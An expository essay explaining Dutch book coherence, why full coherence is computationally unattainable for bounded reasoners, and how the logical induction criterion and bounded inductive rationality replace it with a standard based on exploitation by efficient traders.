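# Exploitability by efficient traders as a standard of coherence for bounded reasoners and AI forecasters

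## Probabilities as betting prices, and why full coherence is out of reach

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Since the 1920s, philosophers and statisticians have used Dutch books to test whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other, and researchers now run similar tests on language models that forecast events. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election.

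A forecaster's probabilities can be read as prices. A *share* in a claim is a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The forecaster's *price* for the claim is the probability it states, taken as the amount at which it would either buy or sell one share. A forecaster that gives 60% to each of "party A wins" and "party B wins" will therefore pay 60 cents for a share in each. A bettor who sells it both shares collects $1.20. At most one of the parties can win, so the bettor pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents, without needing any opinion about the election.

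Prices can also be too low, but only if one of the two parties must win. At 40% each, a bettor can then buy both shares for 80 cents and collect $1. If a third party has a real chance, 40% and 40% are coherent prices, with 20% left for the third party. Whether a set of prices is coherent therefore depends on which outcomes are possible, and most of the difficulty below comes from determining that.

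In general, let the bettor sell *s*ᵢ shares in claim *i* at the forecaster's price *p*ᵢ, with a negative number standing for a purchase. Let *w*ᵢ be 1 if the claim is true in outcome *w* and 0 if it is false. The bettor's gain is

*s*₁(*p*₁ − *w*₁) + *s*₂(*p*₂ − *w*₂) + …

and the bets make a Dutch book if this sum is positive in every possible outcome. A set of prices is *coherent* if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes agrees with all of them. Frank Ramsey remarked in passing in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1930s, that the two ideas match: a bettor can make a Dutch book against a set of prices exactly when the prices are incoherent.

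The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out one direction of the theorem by showing how a bettor can profit when prices break any of three probability rules. If a price is negative, the forecaster pays the bettor to take a ticket that pays $1 or nothing. If a ticket on a certain truth costs 90 cents, the bettor buys it and collects $1. If two claims exclude each other, a ticket on "one or the other" pays exactly what the two separate tickets pay together, so if the prices differ, the bettor can buy the cheaper side and sell the other for a sure profit.

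Conversely, suppose the prices agree with some probability distribution. Then each share costs its average payoff under that distribution, so any finite set of bets has an average gain of zero. The bets therefore cannot make money in every outcome.

The argument needs that second half. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that without it, everyone might be open to sure losses, even people who follow the rules, and then the losses would be no reason to follow them. This matters later because something close to that situation holds for reasoners with limited computing power.

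Deriving a norm from the theorem requires two further premises, that a reasoner's probabilities match its betting prices and that being open to a sure loss is irrational. Both are open to objection. Someone who needs exactly $1 for the bus home may sensibly bet at odd prices, and a forecaster can refuse to bet or never meet a clever bettor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a bettor who took the opposite side of every bet would hand the incoherent forecaster a sure gain. These objections have more force if the problem with incoherence is the lost money itself than if the loss is a symptom of inconsistent valuations. The 60/60 forecaster has valued one election in two incompatible ways, which is a fault even if nobody ever bets. Hájek describes the fault as internal to the reasoner's beliefs and "in principle detectable by you by a priori reasoning alone". Detecting it takes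 only a moment's thought for the election, but much more reasoning for other claims.

### What a coherent reasoner has to know

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it holds in every possible outcome, as all mathematical truths do, so there is no outcome in which 1+1=2 and the claim is false. In that sense 1+1=2 implies the claim. Under the laws of probability, a statement can never be more probable than what it implies, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires the claim to have a probability of zero.

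No probability between 0 and 100% is coherent here. Yet a sensible person who had not computed the digit would say 10%. A bettor who has computed it can buy the share for 10 cents and collect $1 if the claim about the digit is true, or sell it for 10 cents and pay nothing if the claim is false. Either way, the person who said 10% was certain to lose from the start, in the same sense as in the election example.

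Coherence here requires *logical omniscience*, which is certainty about every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one believes. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The philosopher Ian Hacking took it up in 1967, and both men proposed weaker conditions that a limited reasoner might meet. Defenders of the classical argument acknowledge the requirement. Hájek says that its notion of rationality is an ideal for "logically omniscient agents rather than for humans". De Finetti seems not to have wanted to restrict probability to the omniscient. In a 1974 preface, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he allowed that people may be uncertain about something that computation or deduction could settle when they are "not willing or able to make the effort".

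Trying to escape Dutch books can lead a limited reasoner away from good judgment, which is a problem for the view that it should get as close to omniscience as possible. Take a reasoner who gives the digit a one-in-ten chance of being a 7 and has to post a price against a bettor who knows the answer. At 10 cents, it loses 90 cents if the digit is a 7 and 10 cents if it is not, which by its own estimate averages 18 cents. At zero, it loses $1 in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of 10 cents. So the reasoner does better by pretending to be certain that the digit is not a 7, even though 10% looks like the better belief. Pretending also gives it a 90% chance of having posted the one coherent price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, where an extreme price might escape the Dutch book but an intermediate one better reflects the evidence.

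How much logic the test covers depends on which outcomes count as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three versions of the rule that certain truths have probability 1: it may cover only the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), all logical truths, or all necessary truths. The narrowest version treats the claim about the digit of pi as unanalysed, so 10% is coherent after all. But that version also stops counting some sure losses as faults. "If Bob is tall then something is tall" is not a truth of propositional logic, yet anyone who bets against it will lose. The wide versions and the narrow one face different obstacles.

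### The first limit: no program prices every theorem correctly

Under the wide version, no computer program can become fully coherent, however much computation it does. This follows from a short argument like the one Alan Turing used about programs that run forever.

Take a consistent formal system that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose a program P returned a price for every sentence in its language, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute. Now write a second program, D, which runs P on the sentence "D outputs 0" and reverses the result. If the price comes out above one half, D outputs 1. Otherwise D outputs 0. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own code.)

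D always finishes, and the axioms prove the result of any computation that finishes. So if P's price is above one half, D outputs 1, the axioms refute the sentence, and the price should have been 0. If the price is one half or less, D outputs 0, the sentence is a theorem, and the price should have been 1. This construction works against any candidate P, so no computable procedure gives every theorem probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0.

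Prices can still improve over time. A program can prove theorems one after another and raise the price of each to $1 once it is proved, so that every theorem eventually gets the right price. But no program can have all the prices right on any single day.

### The second limit: checking even a finite list is hard

Forecasting questions about elections or court rulings seldom depend on theorems of arithmetic, so the natural fallback is the narrow version, with prices on a finite list of claims built from yes-or-no statements using "and", "or" and "not". A program can always decide whether these prices are coherent, but it may take too long to be practical.

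Contradictions in such lists can be hard to spot. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) describes a doctor who believes that a disease appears only if at least two of three genes are present, while the data show each gene in 60% of patients. Written as prices, that is 60 cents for each gene and $1 for "at least one of these two" for each of the three pairs. The six prices are incoherent because patients would have an average of 1.8 genes, but every patient must have at least two. A bettor can buy the three gene shares for $1.80 and sell the three pair shares for $3, collecting a net $1.20. If one or two genes are present, the bettor owes $1 more than it receives and keeps 20 cents. If none or all three are present, the payments cancel and the bettor keeps $1.20.

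Any five of the six prices are coherent together, so a checker that looked at the list only in smaller groups would find nothing wrong.

The direct way to check whether a whole list of prices is coherent is to write down every combination of true and false for the basic statements, then look for probabilities for those combinations that add up to 100% and match the prices. A claim's price matches if it equals the total probability of the combinations that make the claim true. Ten statements give 1,024 combinations. A hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰, far more than any computer can list.

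Computer scientists describe this difference by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or 5*n*³. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Adding one more statement increases *n*³ by about 3% but doubles 2ⁿ. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as the limit of what is feasible, though this is only a rough guide, since a method that takes *n*⁵⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time and is too slow to use in practice.

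Many problems have solutions that are quick to check, as with a completed sudoku, but no known polynomial-time method for finding them. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time method can verify. A problem is *NP-complete* if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

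Checking whether prices are coherent is NP-complete, as Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* for claims of the form "this or that or the other". The problem is in NP because coherent prices always have a short proof of coherence. For *m* claims, some distribution that agrees with the prices uses at most *m* + 1 of the combinations. The problem is as hard as any in NP because, when every price is $1, it becomes satisfiability, the classic NP-complete problem of deciding whether all the claims can be true together.

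They also showed that the problem is hard even when the claims are simple. If each claim contains at most two statements, ordinary satisfiability can be solved quickly, but the version with probabilities is still NP-complete. Their proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share one. For each point, the claims "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue" are priced at one third each. The claims that no point has two colours and that no linked pair shares a colour are priced at $1. The $1 claims are consistent by themselves, since they all hold if no point has any colour. The one-third prices rule that out, and the whole set is coherent exactly when a legal colouring exists.

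The bettor faces the same difficulty. Either some distribution fits the prices or some list of stakes wins in every outcome, and Georgakopoulos and colleagues use this duality to turn the search for a distribution into what is, in effect, a search for a bettor's stakes. But to confirm that proposed stakes win in every outcome, the bettor must rule out every losing combination of true and false. That task is NP-complete in general, because finding a losing combination is the problem of satisfying clauses with the greatest total weight. A Dutch book may therefore exist against a forecaster without anyone being able to find it, or even recognise it when shown it, in a reasonable time.

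Some checks are still fast. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as lists grow, and short lists are easy to check. The 60/60 election, for example, takes one addition. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also found a polynomial-time method for claims that each involve two statements, as long as the connections between statements never form a loop.

The classical standard was meant to separate reasoners who are open to sure losses from those who are not, but a program that prices all of arithmetic is always open to them, and a forecaster with a long list of related questions may be too, with no practical way of finding out. Under this standard, the forecaster at 60/60 is incoherent, and so is one who says 10% about a digit of pi too remote for anyone to compute. Without it, there are no grounds for faulting either. Requiring coherence only in the long run is hardly better. Garrabrant and colleagues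 note that a reasoner could then put 100% on a program outputting 0 and 100% on the same program outputting 1, until it managed to run the program.

Their proposal keeps the bets but counts only betting strategies that a polynomial-time computation can produce. Can such a standard be less strict than forbidding every Dutch book and still clearly identify some prices as wrong?

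## The logical induction criterion, definition by definition

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits that market. Garrabrant and colleagues call any such market a *logical inductor*. Each of these terms has an exact meaning, and the everyday sense of words like "market" and "exploit" can be misleading.

### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

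A *pricing* is a computable function that gives every sentence of some formal language a rational number between 0 and 1. A *market* is a computable infinite sequence of pricings, *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on, one for each day. If *P*₇(*φ*) = 0.4, the reasoner will buy or sell shares in the sentence *φ* for 40 cents each on day 7. The prices are one reasoner's probabilities as they change over time, and are not set by a crowd of buyers and sellers. Garrabrant and colleagues picture them as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence, in which the reasoner fills in one column a day.

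Writing the prices out avoids having to decide what the reasoner already knows. Most people can see at once that 1+1 is even. With a long sum of ones, they understand the pattern but have to count, and it is unclear whether they knew the answer beforehand. In this setup, the reasoner's beliefs on day *n* are the prices in column *n*, and anything it could have worked out with more time does not count.

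New logical facts enter the market from outside through a *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences *D*₁ ⊆ *D*₂ ⊆ *D*₃ ⊆ …. In the standard example, *D*ₙ holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. Another example would be a shared database to which mathematicians add machine-checked proofs. The sentences need not be mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that the basic statements could be bits in a webcam image. The criterion could therefore apply to forecasts of events.

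The deductive process alone is only a crude guide to belief, because on any given day a sentence either has a proof or does not. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, presents logical induction as a way to assign probabilities to sentences that have not yet been proved or disproved.

The possible outcomes used to judge a bet are *worlds*, each of which assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is *plausible* on day *n* if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in *D*ₙ true. This is a weak requirement. If *D*₁ does not settle whether 1+1=2, some plausible worlds on day 1 make it false. Until the deductive process settles the 87,653rd digit of pi, that digit is a 7 in some plausible worlds and something else in others. As *D*ₙ grows, it rules out more worlds, and in the standard example the worlds that stay plausible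 forever are exactly those consistent with the axioms of arithmetic.

At first, the reasoner faces something close to the narrow test of coherence, which uses only propositional logic. The test covers more as the deductive process produces proofs. Even "if Bob is tall then something is tall" becomes part of the test only through this process, because the process must supply the axioms for "all" and "some".

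### What a trader may do

Suppose that on day 7 a share in *φ* costs 40 cents and a share in *ψ* costs 30 cents, and that a trader buys three shares in *φ* and sells two in *ψ*. It pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so the whole trade is

−0.6 + 3*φ* − 2*ψ*

where −0.6 is the *cash term*. To find what the trade is worth in a particular world, put 1 for each sentence that is true there and 0 for each that is false. If only *φ* is true, the trade is worth +$2.40. If only *ψ* is true, it is worth −$2.60.

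In general, a *trading strategy* for day *n* has the form

*T*ₙ = *c* + *x*₁*φ*₁ + … + *x*ₖ*φ*ₖ, where *c* = −(*x*₁*P*ₙ(*φ*₁) + … + *x*ₖ*P*ₙ(*φ*ₖ))

and a negative *x* stands for a sale. The cash term makes the trader pay the going price for everything. If one puts the day's prices in place of the sentences, the total is therefore always zero, which means that by the reasoner's own probabilities every trade is fair. A trade can be worth something only in a world that differs from the prices.

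The amounts *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are formulas whose inputs can be the prices of any sentences on any day up to and including day *n*. They may use rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and division by a quantity that is never below 1. For example, a trader might compare *φ* with "not not *φ*", which is true in exactly the same plausible worlds, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If *φ* costs 30 cents and "not not *φ*" costs 50 cents, the trader buys a fifth of a share of *φ* and sells a fifth of a share of "not not *φ*". It gains 4 cents in every plausible world, and the formula doesn't depend on what *φ* means.

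A *trader* is an infinite sequence of trading strategies, with one strategy *T*ₙ for each day *n*. It is *efficiently computable* if a single program, given *n*, can write out *T*ₙ in a number of steps bounded by some polynomial in *n*. The trader can therefore do more analysis on day 1,000 than on day 10.

The time limit applies to writing down the formulas, not to computing the prices used in them. The reasoner may need far more than polynomial time to compute its price for *φ*, but a trader only has to write a formula with a variable for that price. It can therefore respond to prices that it could not compute within the limit.

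Polynomial time is also a choice of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as a number of steps proportional to *n*², would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. In a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues write that the limit "is not crucial to the definition".

Nothing so far gives the trader a starting sum or stops it from running up debts. The definition of exploitation takes care of that.

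### What counts as exploitation

Add up everything a trader has done by day *n*. In a world *W*, its holdings are worth the sum, over every day *i* up to *n* and every sentence *φ*, of

(shares in *φ* bought on day *i*) × (*W*(*φ*) − *P*ᵢ(*φ*))

where *W*(*φ*) is 1 if *φ* is true in *W* and 0 if it is false. This is the same sum as the bettor's gain in an ordinary Dutch book, except that it counts purchases instead of sales as positive and runs over many days. Now work it out for every day *n* and for every world that is plausible on that day. The trader *exploits* the market if the resulting collection of numbers has a floor but no ceiling. In other words, there is some amount that the trader never appears to have lost more than, in any world that was plausible at the time, and there is no limit to what it appears to have gained.

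In the first example that Garrabrant and colleagues give, the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose the sentence enters the deductive process on day 100. Until then there may be plausible worlds in which it is false, and on day 99 the trader's holdings are worth −$49.50 in those worlds. From day 100 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the holdings gain 50 cents a day and are worth $500 by day 1,000. Their value never falls below −$49.50 and grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. If the proof had taken a million days, the lower bound would be much lower, but the trader would still exploit the market because the definition allows any finite lower bound.

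The floor rules out traders who merely take a big gamble. Suppose the reasoner prices a claim at 25 cents forever, the axioms neither prove nor refute it, and a trader buys one share a day. The holdings gain 75 cents a day in the plausible worlds where the claim is true and lose 25 cents a day in the others. Both kinds of world always remain plausible, so the value of the holdings has no ceiling and no floor.

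A trader can fail the test even if it makes money again and again. For example, the price of a claim that the deductive process never settles might swing between 40 and 60 cents for ever. A trader buys 10 shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60, then repeats this with 100 shares, then 1,000, multiplying the number by ten each round. Every round ends in profit. But just before the third sale, the trader has spent $400 on shares after earning only $22, so it is $378 down in a world where the claim is false, and this possible loss grows without limit in later rounds. A trader that never holds more than one share gains 20 cents a round and is never more than 40 cents down. This second trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor's prices cannot swing like this for ever.

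The second example from Garrabrant and colleagues concerns two claims, *φ* and *ψ*. The axioms prove "*φ* or *ψ*" but do not prove either claim separately. A trader buys 10 shares in *φ* at 20 cents and 10 in *ψ* at 30 cents, which costs $5 altogether and gives the holding

−5 + 10*φ* + 10*ψ*.

This holding is worth +$15 if both claims are true, +$5 if exactly one is, and −$5 if neither is. Once "*φ* or *ψ*" enters the deductive process, worlds in which neither is true are no longer plausible, so the holding is worth at least +$5 in every plausible world. One such purchase is not exploitation, because the gain is bounded. But if the prices stay the same and the trader repeats the purchase every day, the value of its holdings grows by at least $5 a day in every plausible world, so it exploits the market.

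This counts as exploitation even though neither claim is ever settled, because the definition uses the value of the trader's holdings in each plausible world. In every such world, at least half the shares are worth $1, although no proof will ever establish which half. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a person behind the market who pays $1 on a share when the deductive process proves the claim. In that story, the trader spends $5 a day forever and never gets anything back. They admit that the story is incomplete, and this example shows where it fails.

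The reasoner's prices are still mistaken, because they imply at most a 50% chance that *φ* or *ψ* is true when the deductive process has already proved that one of them is. This is a fault in its valuations whether or not anyone collects a payout, much like the fault Hájek finds in someone open to a Dutch book. If only actual payouts counted, the reasoner could keep any fixed prices on claims that the axioms leave open, including 40 cents for a claim and 40 cents for its negation, the example Garrabrant and colleagues use in an early draft. A trader who buys one share of each every day gains 20 cents a day, though again neither claim can be expected to be proved.

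### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

The permitted formulas are also all continuous. The size of a trade may change very steeply with the price, but it cannot jump, so no trader can buy a whole share at every price below 50 cents and sell one at every other price. Without this restriction, no market could satisfy the criterion.

The difficulty comes from sentences about the market's own prices. A formal language that can describe computations also allows sentences that refer to themselves, including one that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If the reasoner prices this sentence below 50 cents, it is true and a share is worth $1, but at any other price it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader who bought one share at any price below 50 cents, and sold one at any other price, would therefore gain at least 50 cents whatever price the reasoner set.

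A single gain of this kind is bounded, but for every *n* there is a similar sentence about its own price on day *n*. Each day's price is the result of a computation, so a deductive process for arithmetic eventually settles each of these sentences. A trader could wait for one bet to be settled before making the next. It would never have more than 50 cents at risk and would gain at least 50 cents on every bet, so it would exploit every possible market.

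Continuity removes the problem. Suppose the trader buys 10 × (0.5 − *p*) shares at price *p*, up to a limit of one share bought or sold. It buys a full share at 40 cents or below and sells a full share at 60 cents or above. If the reasoner charges 50 cents, the sentence is false and the price is badly wrong, but the trader gains nothing because it does not trade. If the reasoner charges 49.9 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader buys a hundredth of a share and makes half a cent. More generally, a continuous trader who buys a sentence at one price and sells it at another must do neither at some price in between.

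Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices. A trader can make its response steeper every day and approach a sharp cut-off, but it can never reach one. The criterion therefore limits both the traders' computing time and their precision. Because of the second limit, traders can't exploit a price of 50 cents on a false sentence that refers to its own price. But any reasoner that prices such a sentence will be at least 50 cents out, however much computing power it has, so there is little sense in blaming it for the error.

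### A program that satisfies the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that, for any deductive process, there is a computable market that satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to that process. The criterion is weaker than full coherence, which no program can achieve when pricing all of arithmetic.

The construction starts with the easier task of setting prices against one known trader. On day *n* the program is given the trader's formulas and must find prices at which the resulting trade gains almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. If the formulas involve *k* sentences, a list of prices is a point in a *k*-dimensional cube. The construction adjusts any such list by raising each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number the trader would sell, stopping at $1 and at zero. Adding a number of shares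 to a price has no economic meaning, but it works mathematically. The adjustment is continuous because the trader's formulas are. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was.

At that point no price moves, so for each sentence the trader either makes no trade, buys shares at $1, or sells them at $0. None of these can make money in any world.

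The prices at the fixed point may be irrational, so the program cannot always write them as fractions. Instead, it searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true or false. The trade's value varies continuously with the prices, so any prices close enough to the fixed point meet this bound, and the search always ends. The trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, for a total of less than $1.

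The program must prevent infinitely many efficiently computable traders from exploiting it. It does this by pooling them into a single trader and setting prices that the pooled trader cannot exploit. To list the traders, it pairs every computer program with every polynomial and stops each one after the number of steps its polynomial allows. If one has not produced a valid trading strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list. Trader number *k* joins the pool on day *k*, so the program deals with only finitely many at a time.

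Before adding the trades together, the program gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could push the trader's losses past it. Without budgets, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains, and the pool would gain little even though the second trader was exploiting the market. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and is already $3 down in some plausible world, and its next trade could lose another $4 there. The program halves the trade, so that the total loss there is at most $5. A trader that has lost its whole budget in some plausible world does not trade again.

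Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader will need, so the pool contains one copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. The copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights, the pool can never lose more than $2 in total.

On each day n, the program assembles the pool's trading strategy, finds prices at which the pool gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, and publishes them. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploited these prices. Its losses would be bounded, so a copy of it with a large enough budget would never need scaling down and would also gain without limit. The pool contains a fixed fraction of that copy's trades, and the other copies can lose at most $2 between them, so the pool would gain without limit too. But the pool's total gain is less than $1, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices.

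The step that sets the prices uses no logic, since it guards against every combination of truth values, including contradictory ones. The plausible worlds matter only for the budgets. If a trader keeps betting against sentences that the deductive process later proves, it runs out of budget and its trades stop affecting the prices.

This proves that such a program exists, but nobody could use the program for forecasting. It searches through lists of fractions and tests each list against a number of combinations that doubles with every extra sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal". The program has far more computing time than any trader it faces, so the theorem does not show that a reasoner with only the traders' resources could satisfy the criterion.

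### How the criterion differs from forbidding Dutch books

Garrabrant and colleagues call the criterion a weaker version of the condition that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner. This is broadly right, but the criterion is stricter in some respects.

The clearest difference is that the logical induction criterion counts bets against the reasoner only if an efficient program can produce them and they vary continuously with prices. The classical condition counts any winning set of stakes, even one that nobody could find.

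For a single claim, though, the limit on computing time makes little difference. Some very fast program has the 87,653rd digit of pi written into its code. If the reasoner kept the price of "this digit is a 7" at 10 cents forever, that program could exploit the reasoner by betting on the right side every day. The limit matters for infinite families of claims, such as the claims that digit number 2ⁿ of pi is a 7, one for each day *n*. No program can store all the answers, and no known method computes them in a number of steps polynomial in *n*. If no such method exists, and the digits have no pattern that an efficient program could use, the reasoner can keep pricing each new claim at 10 cents without being exploited.

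The definition of winning also changes. A Dutch book has to make money in every possible outcome, but one cent is enough, whereas a trader has to gain without limit. A single profit of 90 cents on a digit of pi therefore does not count. The trader's losses must also stay below a fixed limit in every plausible world, including worlds that later proofs will rule out.

A trader does not need a sure gain to exploit a reasoner. Suppose the reasoner prices a claim at zero forever, and the axioms neither prove nor refute the claim. That price is coherent, because some probability distribution gives the claim probability zero, so there is no Dutch book. But a trader can take a free share every day. It loses nothing in the plausible worlds where the claim is false and gains $1 a day in those where it is true, so the value of its holdings is bounded below but not above. A reasoner can therefore have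 coherent prices every day and still fail the criterion.

The last difference is that the classical condition applies to prices at one moment, while the logical induction criterion applies only to an infinite sequence of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on a finite number of days. But the criterion also lets traders bet on price changes over time. Prices that swing between 40 and 60 cents may be coherent on each day, yet a trader can profit from them by buying low and selling high.

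A forecaster that gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election immediately violates the classical condition. It loses 20 cents to anyone who sells it one share of each party, but it violates the logical induction criterion only if it keeps making mistakes of this kind forever.

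## The case for counting only efficient traders, and the objections

The logical induction criterion disregards any bet that no efficient program could have produced. Garrabrant and colleagues motivate this with an observation by the philosopher Ellery Eells: under de Finetti's definition, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against someone just by knowing one logical fact that the person does not. Spelled out, the argument for a weaker test has three steps:

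1. Losing to a bettor shows a fault in a reasoner only if the reasoner could have avoided the loss with the information and computing power it had.
2. A reasoner generally cannot avoid losing to a bettor who has more information or computing power.
3. A test of the reasoner should therefore count only bets that someone with no more than the reasoner's own resources could have worked out.

Defenders of the classical argument already accept this reasoning for ordinary facts. If a bookmaker has seen how a coin landed and a customer who hasn't seen it gives 50% to heads, the bookmaker can win every time, even though 50% was a sensible probability. Defenders therefore usually require that the bookmaker know no more than the customer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone can construct a true Dutch book from the customer's own probabilities, without knowing more facts than the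 customer does.

This reply limits which facts the bookmaker knows but not how much logical reasoning the bookmaker can do. The bounded-trader standard limits both, so it treats a digit of pi too far out to compute like a coin toss whose result the reasoner has not seen.

### Which losses a reasoner could have avoided

Someone who prices a bet on the value of a digit of pi at 10 cents would probably have avoided a loss by posting a price of zero, but only by luck. The argument works only if the reasoner had a method for finding a better price.

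The criterion does not quite guarantee this, because it counts a loss if an efficient winning program exists, even if nobody could have known which program it was. For example, if ten programs each have a different value for a digit of pi written into their code, one of them has the right digit, but the reasoner has no way to tell which.

The best reply is that exploitation requires unlimited gains. A program can store only finitely many digits, so to keep winning on new claims it must use some pattern. It can keep winning on an old claim only if the reasoner keeps ignoring a proof. In both cases the reasoner has time to notice which programs are winning and change its prices. On this reading, an avoidable loss is one the reasoner could have learned to avoid.

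Some avoidable losses are not worth avoiding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether rationality requires people to look for inconsistencies that come from missing some subtle logical truth, since for most people the attempt would be "both hopeless and counterproductive". The statistician Leonard Savage asked in 1967 for a version of probability theory that took into account the time and effort of thinking, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not. Unlimited losses will eventually outweigh the effort of learning a pattern once, but they may not outweigh the effort of an elaborate check that the reasoner has to repeat every day. So the first step of the argument gives only a necessary condition for a fault, and a reasoner with better uses for its time may have an excuse even when the condition holds.

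### Why polynomial time

The case for counting only efficient traders does not require the limit to be polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because adding, multiplying or composing two polynomials gives another polynomial, so a trader can run one efficient program inside another and remain efficient. Their proof that a logical inductor's prices converge uses a trader that has to track how many shares it holds. On day *n*, this trader writes out 3*n* + 2 formulas that reconstruct all its earlier trades. A polynomial limit leaves room for this bookkeeping, but a very tight limit might not.

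The construction would still work with a stricter limit, since it only requires a way to list the traders, but the resulting market would lack some of the properties proved for logical inductors.

The limit on traders' computing time can decide whether a given set of prices is at fault. Suppose that every day a reasoner assigns a 10% probability to a new claim of the form "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7". A program can compute the *n*th digit in a number of steps polynomial in *n*, so an efficient trader can bet on the right side each time, and the reasoner fails the criterion. With a much tighter limit, the reasoner might pass. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) say in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that they do not know whether a program can guess the *n*th digit better than chance in fewer than about *n* steps.

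A looser limit has the opposite effect. Against polynomial-time traders, a forecast of 10% looked blameless for digit number 2ⁿ, but traders allowed 8ⁿ steps could compute all of those digits, so the same forecast would be a fault.

Polynomial time is therefore best seen as a setting that the user of the standard has to choose. It works well for proving theorems, because the results do not depend on the details of the computer, but it is a poor description of what any particular reasoner can do.

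### Whether reasoner and traders can be equally matched

The known logical inductor has much more computing time than the traders, which is awkward if fairness is the reason for limiting them. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a definite running time for it, because that depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions.

The mismatch in computing power does not undermine the argument, which only requires that the traders have no more resources than the reasoner. A reasoner with a thousand times as much computing power as a trader has less excuse for losing to it. But such a reasoner could meet a far stricter test, so passing this one is weak evidence that it uses its resources well.

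The match cannot be exact, because a logical inductor for arithmetic must be harder to compute than any of its traders. Suppose a reasoner could compute its own prices in polynomial time, and consider again the sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents. The continuity rule normally protects the reasoner. But a trader with as much time as the reasoner can run the reasoner's program, find out the price in advance, and write "buy one share" or "sell one share" into its formula as a constant, which the continuity rule allows. By making one such bet at a time, the trader exploits the market just as a discontinuous trader would.

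How much harder is an open matter for logical inductors, but Oesterheld and colleagues give a precise answer for a related standard. Their agent makes a series of decisions. In each round it picks one of several options, states an estimate of the reward it will get (between 0 and 1), and then receives a reward. A *hypothesis* is a rival program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

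- Its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. The agent has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total by which the rewards fall short of the promises must grow without limit.

No such agent can run within the time limit set for its hypotheses, except in trivial cases. If it could, a hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent was not going to choose, and promise the maximum reward. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

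But the agent needs only slightly more time. If the hypotheses may take a number of steps proportional to *t*² in round *t*, the agent can run in *t*² steps multiplied by a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this by having the hypotheses bid in an auction. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays the reward it promised and keeps the reward that arrives. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, so those that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, such as 1/(*ti*²) for hypothesis number *i* in round *t*. The allowances to any one hypothesis add up without limit, so it can eventually pay for another test. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating rewards on average in the long run.

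This result makes the bounded-trader standard more plausible because it shows that a reasoner can learn from every program within a limit while barely exceeding that limit itself. It does not show that this is possible for a reasoner that must assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic.

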